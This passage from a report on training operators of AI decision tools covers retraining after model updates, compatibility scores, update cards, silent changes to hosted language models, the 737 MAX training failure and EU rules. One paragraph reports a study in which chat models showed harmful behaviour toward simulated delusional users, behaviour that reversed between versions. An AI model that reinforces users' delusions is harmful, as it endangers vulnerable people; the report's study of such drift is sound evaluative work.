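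In the hypothetical example, a worker who copied the tool would agree with it on all 1,000 children and find 37 of the 100 who were in danger. A worker who picked out exactly those 100 would disagree with the tool about 176 children. An evaluator who graded this second worker by later removals would report a sensitivity of 40%. Kawakami and colleagues warned in their 2022 design paper that measuring workers against the model's target assumes that they should learn to act like the model.

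In the Colorado trial, which involved real families, investigations of high-scoring children did not increase. A manager who looked only for greater compliance with high scores would have wrongly concluded that the tool had no effect.

Examining which scores people overrule is more useful than counting how often they do it, since people can overrule a score for bad reasons. For a time, a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to show some incorrect scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool in these cases. A trainer could test for this by mixing a few miscalculated scores into old cases and checking whether trainees reject them more often than correct ones. This would show whether trainees notice a miscalculated score, but not whether they know what to do with a correctly calculated score that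 predicts the wrong thing for their purpose.

### What to add to a metrics lesson

When a tool predicts a stand-in for the outcome of interest, a lesson on its performance figures should first state exactly what it predicts, including the time limit and the number of children the prediction applies to. In Colorado, about 48 of every 100 children with a score of 20 would leave home by court order within two years, compared with about 14 of every 100 with a score of 15. The second figure may surprise people because 15 out of 20 looks like 75%. The tool displayed these probabilities, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

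The lesson should then list the information the model lacks. In Colorado this included everything in the current allegation. In Allegheny it included the details behind the broad allegation categories, the caller's possible motives, and whether a relative with a criminal record had any contact with the child.

Most of the practice should use cases in which the score and the danger point in different directions. The Colorado examples are a good start, and the Allegheny interviews supply two more:

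- A low score when the caller describes a worrying relative who is visiting the child, and whom the model's data do not include.
- A high score that comes largely from separated parents who keep reporting each other.

Trainees also need ordinary cases in which a high score rightly alerts them to a history they would have missed. Otherwise, they may learn to explain away every score they dislike.

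If feedback on these cases shows only whether a court later removed the child, trainees will learn to predict removals. Showing what an investigator found on the first visit would be closer to the worker's question, but for most neglect reports this information exists only if somebody chose to investigate. Allegheny County also scores abuse reports and investigates all of them whatever the score, so trainers could use low-scoring abuse cases with known findings, although the lessons may not fully apply to neglect.

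## What happens to users when a model is retrained

Some of Allegheny's call screeners thought that the current allegation hardly affected a family's score. A 2018 change to the model had apparently made that belief out of date. Operators learn from experience where they can trust a model, and an update can make that knowledge wrong without changing anything they see on their screens.

### A more accurate model, a worse team

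Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with a game in which online workers inspected 150 box-like objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

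Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the right answers were random. They could learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares, only from the result shown after each round.

After 75 rounds, a new version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time replaced the old one. For one group, the weak spot stayed the same. For another, it shrank to part of the old one, such as small blue squares. For a third, it moved, so the new version misjudged some objects that the old one had got right.

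Players' results improved when an update to Marvin introduced no new errors. After the update that introduced new errors, players did worse than they would have with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate than before. Their results recovered once they learned where Marvin made the new errors.

The payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose a player knows the old weak spot perfectly, and all the errors of the third group's new version fall outside it.

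| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, weak spot known | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| Update without new errors, old habits | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| Update with only new errors, old habits | 65% | 15% | 0.2 cents |
| Either update, new weak spot known | 85% | 0% | 3.4 cents |

A player who keeps their habits from before the update pays to check every blue square, though Marvin is now right about those, and accepts its answers on objects it now gets wrong. These habits cost the player 3 cents a round, while the better model is worth only 0.2 cents a round to a player who has fully relearned it. Five rounds of old habits would therefore cancel the benefit of the update over the remaining 75 rounds.

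The size of the loss depends on the payoffs, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes work. Professionals may also spot wrong answers that players of this game could not, because they know their job. But the players learned the correct answer after every round, which few operators do, so old habits could last much longer in a hospital. The experiment compared kinds of update but didn't test ways of preparing people for them, so it doesn't show how much training would have helped.

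### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues propose measuring how much of the old version's success an update preserves:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A score of 100% means that the new version makes no new errors. Their example is a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. With hypothetical counts for 1,000 patients, the example could look like this:

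| Right predictions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 elderly patients | 100 | 80 |
| 900 other patients | 850 | 900 |
| All 1,000 patients | 950 | 980 |

The new version makes 20 errors, all on patients the old version got right. Both versions are right about 930 patients, so the compatibility score is 930 / 950 = 97.9%. But among the elderly patients, accuracy has fallen from 100% to 80%. Suppose the doctor accepts every prediction for an elderly patient and carefully checks all the others. Before the update, the doctor accepted no wrong predictions. Now the doctor accepts 20, and still checks 900 predictions that no longer need checking.

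A score of 97.9% is the lowest possible at these levels of accuracy, even though it sounds high, because a model with 20 errors can't make more than 20 new ones. If the errors had fallen at random among the 1,000 patients, the score would have been about 98.0%. For an accurate model, then, the overall score is almost no help in telling whether new errors are concentrated where operators have stopped checking. The share of remaining errors that are new (here, all of them) and the score within each group of patients are more useful.

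Which groups of cases matter depends on the user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a system that judges whether skin moles are cancerous. An update raises its overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% for moles on the face, which are one doctor's speciality. That doctor may notice the drop and stop trusting the system altogether, or may miss it and go on trusting the system. In the paper's experiments, giving extra weight to a user's own past cases when retraining a model improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by over 300% for one user. But a hospital would find it hard to train its staff together if each of them had a different version of the model.

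Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training one model on 200 past cases and a second on 5,000, as a developer might after collecting more data. They used two common types of model and averaged the results over 500 repetitions.

| Prediction | Type of model | AUC, old to new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 72% |
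| Reoffending | Small neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 53% |
| Failure to repay a loan | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 66% |
| Failure to repay a loan | Small neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Small neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 76% |

The AUC rose every time, but the new models were wrong on 24% to 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right. The new models were trained on twenty-five times as much data, which is a bigger change than most routine updates involve, so a typical update may cause fewer of these errors.

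The 40% score also shows that a better AUC does not guarantee more right answers. If the old model for deaths in hospital had been right about 70% of patients, the new one would have been wrong about at least 42% of them (0.6 × 0.7). An employer should therefore ask for results at the threshold its staff use.

Developers can reduce new errors by changing how they train the model. Training normally penalises all errors in the same way, but Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. At first this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. The longer version of their paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), concludes that current machine-learning algorithms do not produce compatible updates by themselves. A hospital that wants compatible updates probably has to ask its supplier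 for them.

### Noticing that an update has made things worse

An update can also make a model worse overall, and people may not notice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 online participants and a simple computer game in which a software agent crosses a board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The system then offered an updated agent that matched their corrections more closely but did not necessarily play better.

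One group only read a notice that the agent had been updated, and the new version took over automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the comparison on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

Participants who saw the board with the largest difference were best at choosing the version that played better on average over 18 boards. Their advantage was greatest when the update was harmful, when they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for participants who saw the board they had corrected. Participants in the second group therefore accepted 58% of the harmful updates, although the instructions had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

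Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that updates are improvements, and cite earlier studies in which users kept trusting a model after an update made it perform worse. That tendency probably played a part, but the group with 42.0% had also seen misleading evidence. An update based on someone's corrections is likely to look good on the board they corrected, even if it does worse elsewhere. When the update was an improvement on that board, this group recognised it more often than the group that saw the largest difference (89.8% against 77.7%). Hospital staff could be misled in the same way if a supplier demonstrates a new version on the cases that led to the complaint.

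Participants were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of comparison. They even rated the corrected board more helpful than the board with the largest difference for seeing what their feedback had changed. As with the hotel-review tutorials, satisfaction was a poor indicator of what people had learned.

A single dramatic case can also mislead. If a new version is better on 99 kinds of case but much worse on one, showing only that one would put people off a good update. The largest difference in this study usually favoured the better agent, but the study used only 18 boards and a handful of ready-made agents. Trainers who use such examples should also say how common each kind of case is.

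### How slowly people revise their expectations

Operators' expectations may lag behind a new version's performance even when they see its results. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each of the ten trials in a task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

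Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, it started about 3 points higher on the next, even though the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), by the same researchers, reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved about as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. People were more likely to change an estimate when the result surprised them. This suggests that a run of unremarkable results will do little to change an operator's mind, and that a trainer should look for surprising cases. Some estimates may have stayed the same because participants rounded their answers or grew tired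 of the question, so an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing.

Neither analysis involved a model update, which creates a further problem that would slow down even a perfect reasoner. Suppose an operator has seen a model get 95 of 100 cases right. Without the operator's knowledge, the model is then replaced by a version that gets only 80% of such cases right, and it gets 16 of the next 20 right. The operator's running total is now 111 out of 120, or 92.5%. An operator who adjusts their estimate only half as far as they should would put the model's accuracy at about 94%.

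If the operator knows about the replacement, most of the old record no longer counts. An operator who gives it the weight of only ten cases would estimate (9.5 + 16) / 30 = 85% after the same 20 results. Telling operators the date of an update is useful mainly because it lets them start a new count.

### Update opacity and update cards

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that even after such an announcement, an operator may not know why the model's output changed. In his example, a doctor enters the same symptoms and history for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. The later diagnosis isn't necessarily better. He uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't say why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. The usual explanation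 tools don't help, because they describe only how the current version reached its answer.

Similarly, if two hospitals each retrain the same product on their own patients' data, a doctor who works at both could get conflicting advice about the same patient on the same day.

Hatherley argues that unexplained changes to a model differ from unexplained changes in human experts' views or clinical guidelines, because people can answer questions about why they changed their minds and a model can affect far more decisions at once. He also points out that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent changes to the rules on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful.

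As a partial remedy, he discusses update cards, short documents that tell users what has changed. A card could list the new performance figures, changes in the patients behind the training data, new limitations and biases, and whether the model now diagnoses a condition more or less readily. For the readmission model, it might include these lines:

- Overall, the new version is right about 98 of 100 patients (previously 95).
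- For elderly patients, it is right about 80 of 100 (previously all 100).
- All of the errors we found in testing were in this group.

Hatherley himself has doubts about the cards. A developer who updates a model every other day can hardly write a card for each update. Cards also give busy people more to read and could overload them. And because cards describe the model in general, they don't explain why it changed its answer for a particular patient.

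The last objection is correct that the card above can't explain any single prediction, but the doctor doesn't need it to. From the card, the doctor can learn to stop accepting predictions for elderly patients without checking them. The objections about frequency and overload are more serious in practice. They are reasons to install updates in batches where safety allows, and to limit the card to changes that should alter what operators do. A card that reports only a new AUC would take up operators' time without helping them.

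A high compatibility score would reduce the need for cards, but Hatherley notes that it can limit how much an update improves the model. Calculating the score also requires known right answers, which are hard to agree on for a condition such as sepsis. He leaves open how to train users for changes they can't fully understand.

### A refresher built from the two versions

No experiment seems to have tested a complete refresher course after a model update, so the following procedure is an inference from the studies above and the earlier experiments on practice and feedback.

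The hospital, or the supplier on its behalf, collects past cases with known outcomes and runs both the old and new versions of the model on them, using the threshold that staff will use. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and also on new ones. Somebody should inspect the cases in which the two versions give different results. The share of such cases does not measure harm, because some changes are improvements.

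**2. Sorting the changes by group.** Staff need to know which errors have appeared or disappeared, and in what kinds of case. The groups should be ones they can recognise at work, such as patients' age, type of scanner or ward. New missed cases and new false alarms belong in separate lists, because practice on one kind of failure did not carry over to another in the Berlin simulator.

A small group gives only a rough estimate of the rate of new errors. If the new version makes no new errors in 100 cases from a group, the true rate could still be about 3%. With only ten cases, it could be about 26%. Anyone who compares dozens of groups will also find some apparent clusters by chance, so they should confirm a pattern on the fresh cases before anyone teaches it.

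**3. Recomputing what a flag means.** Suppose the screening clinic's new version has 92% sensitivity and 95% specificity, where the old one had 90% for both. Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, the new version finds 92 and gives 495 false alarms. The positive predictive value rises from 8.3% to 15.7%, so about one flag in six is now right instead of one in twelve. Nurses who have learned to expect mostly false alarms need to be told about this improvement as much as they would about a decline.

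The clinic may also have to change its threshold, because a score of 60 from the new version can indicate a different risk than a 60 from the old one. As with the sepsis alerts, it should calculate predictive values separately for each important group that has enough cases.

**4. Practice on the changed cases.** Operators judge each case, then see both versions' outputs and the right answer. Trainers can start with the clearest contrasts, as Solomon's experiment suggests. They should include improvements as well as new errors, and state how often each occurs. A refresher that covers only new errors could make people rely on the model too little, as practice on an AI's mistakes may have done in the hotel-review experiment.

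Trainees should also see how well they do on such cases without the model. If the model is right for 80 of 100 elderly patients, a doctor should usually overrule it only if their own record with such patients is better.

**5. Trainers should test operators on new cases with known answers.** The test should measure appropriate reliance both for patient groups where the model's performance changed and for those where it didn't, to check that new caution about elderly patients hasn't spread to others. Ten new errors are too few to judge one operator reliably, but if 20 operators each see ten, their 200 decisions are enough to judge the course. A large hospital could also train half its staff first and give both halves the same test.

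### When a notice is enough

Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users is always practical. Developers may release updates too often, each update can change the model's behaviour in many ways at once, and it is often impossible to summarise the changes in terms people understand. A full course after every update would waste time, and comparing the old and new versions can show how much retraining users need.

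| What the comparison shows | What operators need |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors, no sign of new ones in adequately sized groups, and flags that mean about the same | A notice |
| Few new errors, but different scores, thresholds or predictive values | A notice with the new figures and a few worked examples |
| New errors in a group that operators can recognise | Practice and a test before they use the new version |
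| Many new errors with no recognisable pattern | More checking of all outputs, or the old version until the supplier fixes the problem |

For the case in the first row, a notice is enough because operators' old habits remain safe. At worst, they keep making some checks that are no longer necessary. The notice should still give the date of the change, what the hospital tested and what it found. Without these details, people may assume that the updated model is better.

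In the last row, training can't solve the problem, because nobody can tell operators which outputs to doubt. Asking the supplier for a more compatible version makes most sense here, even if that version is slightly less accurate. Aviation authorities likewise match the amount of retraining to the size of a change. A hospital should also check its figures between updates, because the sepsis alerts in Michigan changed when the patient population changed.

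### Language models that change without the user's choice

All of this assumes that somebody knows about the update and can still run the old version. Both assumptions may be false for a hosted language model, which runs on a provider's computers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a provider's new model version can change how a product behaves even when the product's own code has not changed. New instructions to the model or changes to the documents it searches can do the same.

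In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often such changes happen. Every hour for over four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first pieces of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or nearly one per model per year of monitoring. None affected the 19 models they reached through OpenAI. When they asked four other providers about some of the earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The results show that customers can't assume a provider will tell them about a change, but the method can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or software, or show whether the answers got better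 or worse.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that a provider can switch a model to a newer version while keeping the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of this in ChatGPT-5. They tested the same model name twice, two months apart, in long conversations where another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. They used only 14 scenarios, so the size of the change is uncertain.

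Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model can behave differently in a chat window than when software sends it requests directly. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour with direct requests as in the chat window. A hospital whose staff use the chat window would therefore have to test the model there, even though automated tests are easier to run with direct requests.

A language model's answers also vary without any update. One comparison found that when the same version was asked the same questions again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for another. Anyone who compares two versions should first run the same version twice to measure this variation, and count only the changes that exceed it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, and one written the next day failed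 a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation.

The same paper found that results changed much more on some kinds of task than on others between versions, and that an overall score can hide this. The test set should therefore cover each kind of task that staff give the model. Testers should also check the content of the answers, because counting how often the model answers or declines would miss a wrong dose in a fluent reply.

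A hospital can ask the provider for a version that stays fixed, though some of the suspected changes Chauvin and colleagues found were in models with fixed names. It can also run its own test cases every week and save the answers. Once the provider has withdrawn the old version, trainers can use its saved answers for the side-by-side comparison.

Where the model changes too often even for this, the course should rely mainly on checks that don't depend on the version, such as comparing every finding in an AI's advice with the patient's record. A list of warning signs that GPT-4o tended to miss in the first Lahore trial may already have been wrong for ChatGPT-5.1 in the third, so lessons of that kind should include the model version and test date.

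## Aircraft and medical devices: deciding how much retraining a change requires

When a pilot qualified on one version of the Boeing 737 moves to a newer one, someone must decide how much training the pilot needs. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assigns this decision to a Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA staff who evaluate new and modified aircraft. A hospital that uses a retrained AI model faces a similar decision, usually without such a board.

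### How the board compares two aircraft

The manufacturer makes the first proposal. Under the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the agency's current guidance, it chooses a base aircraft that pilots already know, lists the differences that could affect them, and proposes a level of training for each. The board then tests the proposal on pilots who are experienced on the base aircraft. It has three main tests:

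- **Equivalence.** Pilots take a flight check in the base aircraft and then in the new one, without any training on the new one. If they pass, reading or a short lesson is enough.
- **Handling.** Pilots fly selected manoeuvres in both aircraft, again without training. If they fail, they need the most demanding level of training and a separate qualification.
- **Training.** Pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course and a check, and then fly realistic routes with typical weather and air traffic control.

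The board publishes the minimum levels in a table. Airlines can train their pilots more thoroughly than the table requires, but not less.

### Five levels of training

The examples below come from the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) on the 737.

| Level | How pilots learn the difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | A newer software version for the flight management computer |
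| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | A system that warns of running off the end of the runway |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | A new flight management system in the old 737-200 |
| D | Practice on a device that reproduces flight in real time | New flat-panel displays in the 737-300 |
| E | Practice in a high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft | The 737 MAX, for pilots of the previous generation (since 2020) |

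The levels depend on what pilots must be able to do. Level A is for changes with "no safety impact if information is not reviewed or is forgotten", such as an engine mount that damps vibration differently. Level B is for changes that pilots have to understand but that don't require a new skill. Level C teaches a single skill, and level D teaches several skills that pilots must use together. Level E usually means that the aircraft handles differently.

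A second scale, also from A to E, sets how the airline checks what pilots have learned. It runs from no check at the time of training, through an oral or written test, to a full check in a simulator. A rating of C/B means practice on a training device followed by a knowledge test.

The overall rating for two aircraft is the highest level given to any single difference between them. This is easy to calculate, but fifty changes that each need a short lesson are still rated level B overall, even if together they confuse a pilot. The rating also depends on which aircraft the pilot is moving from. Pilots moving from the 737 MAX to the previous generation need only level B training, while those moving the other way need a simulator.

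### A function the crews had not heard of

The 737 MAX has a flight-control function that the previous generation lacked, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gets too high while pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moves the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down and help prevent a stall.

MCAS originally relied on a single sensor for this angle. If the sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. A review by the FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

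The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* explains why crews did not know about MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. In 2016, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing also assumed that pilots would treat a faulty activation like any other runaway stabiliser, which they already had a checklist for.

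The board tested the aircraft in the summer of 2016 and chose level B training. Pilots who flew the previous generation of the aircraft could therefore qualify by taking a computer lesson, which did not cover MCAS.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In their report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues cite a US National Transportation Safety Board review of these flights and a third that narrowly avoided crashing. The crews had responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

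After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this fault to the flight manual. The second crash came four months later. This fits the Berlin finding that warnings help less than practice, but one accident in an aircraft with a serious design fault is weak evidence about training.

### What the board required afterwards

The board's first response to the crashes was still to call for ground training. It tested Boeing's revised software in March 2019. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Board Sees No Need for New Boeing 737 Max Simulator Training* (2019), the board found MCAS "operationally suitable" in a draft report the next month and made it a special topic in ground training. The draft did not require simulator training, and no US airline had a simulator specific to the MAX.

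The final requirements, in November 2020, were much stricter. All pilots had to study MCAS and seven checklists before flying the MAX, and complete five exercises in a full flight simulator:

- Each pilot triggers MCAS in an approaching or full stall and recovers.
- Each pilot handles a runaway stabiliser and moves it by hand.
- Each pilot uses manual trim (adjusting the stabiliser by hand) during an approach, a go-around and levelling off.
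- The crew experiences a disagreement between the flight control computers and lands.
- The crew takes off with a sensor that wrongly reports a high angle, gets unreliable airspeed readings, and flies a go-around.

Pilots have to repeat some of this practice at least every 36 months. An FAA notice also added simulator training for pilots of the previous generation of the aircraft, because its warning, air-data and stabiliser systems resemble those of the MAX. The investigation of a new function had shown that pilots of the older aircraft needed extra training too.

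The 2020 table still rates MCAS at level B and records no change in flight characteristics or procedures. The simulator exercises come from a separate appendix. This difference makes sense because pilots have nothing new to do when MCAS works, but must recognise the fault among several alarms and trim the aircraft by hand when it fails. A hospital would repeat the original mistake if it set the amount of training by how well a new model usually performs, without considering what staff must do when the model is wrong.

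The case does not show that simulator training would have prevented either crash. Boeing also changed the software before the MAX flew passengers again, so the safety of later flights can't be credited to training alone.

The FAA has since changed its method. Its 2025 guidance tells the board to consider the number and total size of the changes, and to choose a base aircraft that reveals changes over the whole life of the design. The board must also include pilots of varying experience from American and foreign airlines when it evaluates large passenger aircraft. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* traces this requirement to a law passed after the MAX crashes.

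For the 737-10, a new variant of the MAX, the board used eight pilots from the United States, Canada and Ireland. A 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* lists their experience as 2,600 to 35,000, presumably flying hours, which is a wide range but includes no beginners. A hospital should likewise test a new version on temporary and night staff as well as on the enthusiasts who helped choose the system.

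### Explaining a change to people who know the old system

Kahn and colleagues use the MAX to compare how Boeing and Airbus design automation. Airbus sets hard limits, so the computer blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range. Boeing sets soft limits, which warn the pilot but let the pilot override them. Both approaches have good safety records when the manufacturer applies them consistently and pilots know what to expect.

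In 2009, ice on an Air France Airbus led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew, faced with many alerts, then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Some investigators and commentators worried that protective automation had left pilots with too little practice in flying by hand.

Pilots could override MCAS, as Boeing's approach requires, but Boeing also had a principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. MCAS may have broken that principle, because it moved the stabiliser by itself and nobody had explained it to pilots. Kahn and colleagues advise developers to keep to one design philosophy across upgrades, and to make any departure from it clear to existing users and justify it to them.

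Suppose a hospital's software has always suggested tests for doctors to order, and a new version orders some tests itself. A performance summary would not prepare doctors for this change. The hospital should explain what the software used to do, what it does now and why, how to recognise an automatic order, and how to cancel it.

A release note is unlikely to be enough for a change of this kind. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 over misuse of its driver-assistance system, it sent them a software update with more alerts and checks. Drivers got no training, only a text summary they could ignore. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update four months later. Tesla had no way of knowing whether drivers had understood the change, though the case does not prove that training would have helped.

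### Medical AI that changes under an agreed plan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, normally requires a new authorisation when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an AI product. This could mean an application each time the manufacturer retrains a model. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, submitted with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

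Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises a plan's three parts as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suitable changes keep the device's intended use and are specific enough to test against criteria set in advance. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a lung-scan model on data from more patients to raise its sensitivity, or to make it work with another type of scanner. Turning a model that finds lung nodules into one that recommends treatment would need a new application. A planned change that failed its tests would also need one if the manufacturer still wanted to release it.

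The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) also calls for the plan to describe how the manufacturer will inform users about updates and, where appropriate, train them. The manufacturer should state in the labelling that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, and should revise the labelling as it makes changes.

This is less demanding than the aviation system. The FDA has no scale from A to E, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves much of the decision to the manufacturer. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep training short, as Boeing did. Targets for overall accuracy can also hide new errors in one group of patients, so manufacturers could include in the plan's criteria a minimum compatibility score for each important group.

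### What works for a model that changes every month

The aviation process is too slow to repeat for each update of an AI model. The first evaluation of the MAX took about a year from the flight tests to the published report. The board's record for the 737 lists eight revisions between July 2017 and August 2026, or about one every 16 months, and some concerned optional equipment. A model retrained every month would have changed 109 times in that period.

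The list of differences is even harder to transfer to AI systems. Boeing's engineers know that a switch has moved because they moved it. Retraining can change a model's output for any input, and nobody writes those changes down. Running both versions on old cases reveals only some of them, so the list will always be incomplete. In the MAX case, leaving just one function out of the crew manual had terrible consequences.

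Level A also needs a stricter reading. The FAA allows it for differences that are obvious once pointed out, such as a radio panel in a new place. A radiologist who reads that the new version misses more small lesions near the heart still can't see when it misses one. Level A's other condition, that nothing bad happens if people forget the information, is still a good test of whether a notice is enough.

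Hospitals would gain most from copying the equivalence test. Comparing two versions of a model shows how the software has changed, but not whether people with habits from the old version can use the new one safely. A hospital could give the same archived scans to 40 radiologists who know the old version. Half the radiologists would see the old version's output and half would see the new version's, without any training on the change. If the second group does worse on some type of patient, staff need training on those cases before the new version goes live. In the assembly-line game by Bansal and colleagues, the update made Marvin more accurate but moved its weak spot, so it would have failed this test.

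For monthly updates, hospitals could combine this test with the FDA's idea of agreeing on criteria in advance. The supplier and the hospital would decide which results require a notice, a lesson or practice, and would run tests on staff only for the larger changes.

They would have to choose the baseline carefully. Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in elderly patients, and the hospital retrains staff whenever a single update lowers this figure by more than two percentage points. If each monthly update lowers it by one point, the model will find only 78% after a year, and the rule will never have required retraining. If the hospital instead compared each version with the one on which staff last trained, it would retrain them at the third update. The FAA's instruction to look at changes over a design's whole life addresses the same problem.

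The separate ratings for each direction are also useful. When a hospital withdraws a faulty update, its staff return to an old version whose errors they may have forgotten. Doctors who work at two hospitals may switch between versions every week. The FAA has not fully solved this problem. Its 2026 draft covers a new system for measuring the wing's angle to the air, but the board did not evaluate what pilots need when they return to a MAX without that system.

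Practice is easier to arrange for AI than for aircraft. A hospital can run the real model on archived cases, so it doesn't need an expensive simulator, though this won't reproduce the interruptions and time pressure of a ward.

When a model changes too often for lessons on each version, its operators could instead practise skills they need with every version. Three of the five simulator exercises required for the MAX cover faults or skills that also matter on the previous generation of the 737 (a runaway stabiliser, manual trim and unreliable airspeed). Pilots of both generations repeat that practice at least every three years, whether or not the software has changed. Radiologists could similarly read a set of scans without the model at regular intervals, so that they can still judge a scan themselves when a new version gets it wrong.

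## What laws and official guidance require of operator training

No general rule on AI specifies operators' training as precisely as the FAA's tables do for pilots. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, applies to both companies and public bodies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) bind only government departments and agencies. The data-protection authorities of the UK and the EU have published advice on training, but this advice has no legal force of its own.

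### AI literacy for all staff

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 to every organisation that develops AI systems or uses them at work, whether the users are office workers with a chatbot or radiologists. The original wording required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf.

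The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", replaced this wording in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still consider what staff already know, where staff will use the system and whom it affects. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on small firms. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

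The old wording didn't guarantee much, because "to their best extent" was a large qualification, but an inspector could at least have asked whether a nurse's knowledge was sufficient for the system she used. Under the new wording, an employer who runs a relevant course has probably complied, even if nobody learned from it. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a statement from a training platform, welcomed the change as pragmatic.

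### Competent overseers for high-risk systems

The AI Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk. These include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, and AI in products such as medical devices. Three articles matter most for operators, and the Omnibus did not change their wording:

- **Article 13** requires the supplier to state the system's accuracy, the measures used and the circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the supplier must also report performance for particular groups and explain how to interpret the output.
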